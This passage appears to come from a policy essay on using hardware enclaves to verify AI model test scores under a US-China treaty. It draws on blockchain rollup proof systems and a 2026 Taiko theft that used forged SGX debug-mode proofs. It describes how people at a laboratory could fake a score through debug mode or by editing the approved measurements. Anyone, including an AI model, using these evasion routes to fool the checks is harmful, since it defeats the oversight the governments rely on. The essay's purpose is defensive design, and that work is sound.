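| Base | An enclave proof or a zero-knowledge proof after five days, or both after one day | Amazon |
| Automata's prover | A signature from an attested SGX enclave, usually as a second check beside a rollup's main proof | Intel |

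Taiko's *Proving System* lists four kinds of proof. Two come from SGX enclaves that run different Ethereum programs, Geth and Reth, and two come from the zero-knowledge systems RISC0 and SP1. Taiko doesn't accept two SGX proofs alone, but it does accept two zero-knowledge proofs, so it can work without any enclave.

Pairing an enclave with a zero-knowledge proof follows an idea in Justin Drake's *2FA zk-rollups using SGX*, which treats the enclave as a second factor, like the code a bank sends to a customer's phone. Zero-knowledge systems are complicated and may contain bugs, but an Intel chip is unlikely to have a matching bug. An enclave and a proof system probably have less in common than any two enclaves do. The pairing suits rollups because their programs are small enough to prove routinely.

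Base, a rollup started by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, finalizes results sooner when two kinds of proof agree. According to Base's *Proof System*, an enclave in Amazon's cloud normally provides the first proof. It re-executes the transactions and signs only if its own result matches the claimed one. If nobody objects, the result becomes final after a waiting period, which Base first set at seven days and later cut to five. Anyone can shorten the wait to one day by adding a zero-knowledge proof that confirms the result. A zero-knowledge proof can also overturn a false result from the enclave. The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* reports that the combined system was working by 21 May 2026.

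A treaty could borrow this graded rule. If the American and Chinese scores matched, the laboratory could release its model at once. If China's machine broke down, the laboratory would have to wait for a fixed period while inspectors looked for other evidence, so a breakdown could delay the release but not block it permanently.

A strict two-proof rule can also get stuck. Meadowlark14896 (2026), in *AggregateVerifier bond permanently locked when proof threshold 2*, reported in an audit contest for Base's code that if the contract required two proofs and someone disabled one of the two verifiers, the result could never become final and the operator's deposit would stay locked forever. Treaty parties should agree beforehand on what to do if they must withdraw one vendor's enclave because of a newly discovered flaw.

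Automata's *TEE Prover* uses only Intel SGX. Rollups can add it to their main proof system, and a smart contract checks both the enclave's attestation and its result. Other projects have postponed using several vendors. *TEE-as-Verifier for BitVM-style bridges*, for example, describes a Bitcoin project that uses Amazon's Nitro by default and leaves attestation across vendors to a later phase.

### Forged proofs from unbroken hardware

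On 22 June 2026, an attacker stole about $1.7 million from Taiko with forged SGX proofs. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to two mistakes, neither involving a flaw in Intel's chip.

SGX has a debug mode that lets a developer read and change an enclave's memory. Turning it on does not change the program's measurement, but sets a flag in another part of the attestation. Taiko's contract did not check that flag. The private key that Taiko used to approve its enclave software was also in a public GitHub repository.

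The attacker used the leaked key to start Taiko's program in debug mode on a real Intel chip. The chip produced a genuine attestation with the approved measurement, and the contract registered the enclave. The attacker then read the enclave's signing key from its memory, signed a false set of balances, and withdrew the money.

Taiko already required two proofs at the time. According to L2BEAT, a website that tracks rollups, one had to come from the SGX enclave running Geth, and the other could come from any of the remaining three systems, including the second SGX enclave, so two SGX proofs were enough. Running different programs in the two enclaves should have helped against an error in either program, but not against an attacker who could get signing keys out of SGX enclaves in general.

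Taiko halted its blockchain. L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia* shows a gap of almost eight days in the transaction data that Taiko posts to Ethereum. On 3 August, an upgrade made at least one zero-knowledge proof compulsory.

The same mistake could affect the laboratory's test. Other enclaves, including Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, also have debug modes. If both governments verified attestations with copies of one program, and that program ignored the debug flag, people at the laboratory could start the Chinese machine in debug mode and rewrite its score in memory. They would not need an interposer or a stolen vendor key, and the measurement, certificate chain and nonces would all be correct. Each government should therefore write, or at least test, its own verifier, and the tests should include attestations that the verifier ought to reject.

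Another weak point in Taiko's rules is the group of people who can change them. L2BEAT reports that four of the five members of Taiko's security council can replace its contracts immediately. Anyone who controlled those four could approve false balances without forging a proof. In a two-vendor check, whoever can edit the list of approved measurements has the same power, so any change should need signatures from both governments.

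### How operators responded to the physical attacks

The attacks of autumn 2025 were a serious problem for networks that let anyone join with a valid attestation. WireTap used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain for private data, and received the secret from which the network derives its encryption keys. TEE.fail got a forged report past Automata's verifier, also on a test network.

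*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* surveys the networks' responses. Every network that published a response either already controlled who could run a machine or began to do so, and none said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation. Secret now admits machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud automatically because Microsoft signs their attestations, while other machines must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote.

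These networks found that an attestation shows what a chip is running but not where the chip is. According to the survey, a TDX report from Google's cloud contains nothing to show that the machine is in a Google building. Anyone could start the same published firmware at home and get a report that looks identical.

Two projects are trying to fill this gap. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let a data centre's operator sign a statement that it controls a particular chip. The specification exists, but Intel had not released the tools when the survey appeared. The other, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a machine is where its operator claims. This is slow because they have to check each processor.

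Blockchain operators have dealt with physical attacks mainly by trusting large cloud companies to guard their buildings. That is reasonable when the likely attacker is a thief. The survey questions whether it works against governments, which can secretly order a company in their jurisdiction to cooperate. In the laboratory's test, the host government is the suspected attacker, so China has little reason to trust its account of who has had physical access to the machine.

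Proof of Cloud's method suits a treaty better than it suits a blockchain, because two governments would have only a handful of machines to confirm. At the end of the test, the guards already in the room could sign a joint statement that nobody had opened the machine, to accompany the attestation of what the chip ran.

### From payments to AI models

Errors in a rollup are easier to correct than errors in an AI test because the underlying data is public. Anyone can download Base's transactions and recalculate the balances. The enclave produces a result quickly, and a false one can be overturned during the waiting period. Nobody outside the guarded room can recalculate the score of an AI model with secret weights.

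Failures are also easier to notice when money is stolen. Taiko stopped its blockchain on the day of the theft. A false score of 140 from the AI check looks just like a true one, so the error might be discovered only after somebody had used the model to do harm.

Large deposits encourage people to look for flaws. Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1* puts the money in Base at $7.4 billion. If a system holding that much survived for years, that would be fairly good evidence that ordinary criminals couldn't break it. It would be much weaker evidence that states couldn't, because an intelligence agency that could forge enclave reports would be foolish to reveal the ability by stealing a few million dollars.

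Most rollups also have no secrets to protect. Habib and colleagues state that their design does not guarantee confidentiality. Such a rollup can therefore add any number of enclaves without risking a leak, whereas each enclave in the laboratory's test holds another copy of the weights.

The software carries over better, because a language model converted to exact whole-number arithmetic is a deterministic program like a rollup's, only much larger. An Intel TDX machine and a Hygon CSV machine could each run a small model converted this way, hash its answers and sign the hash, using a key list like TeeRollup's. If the model's weights were already public, the two countries could try this without risking any secrets.
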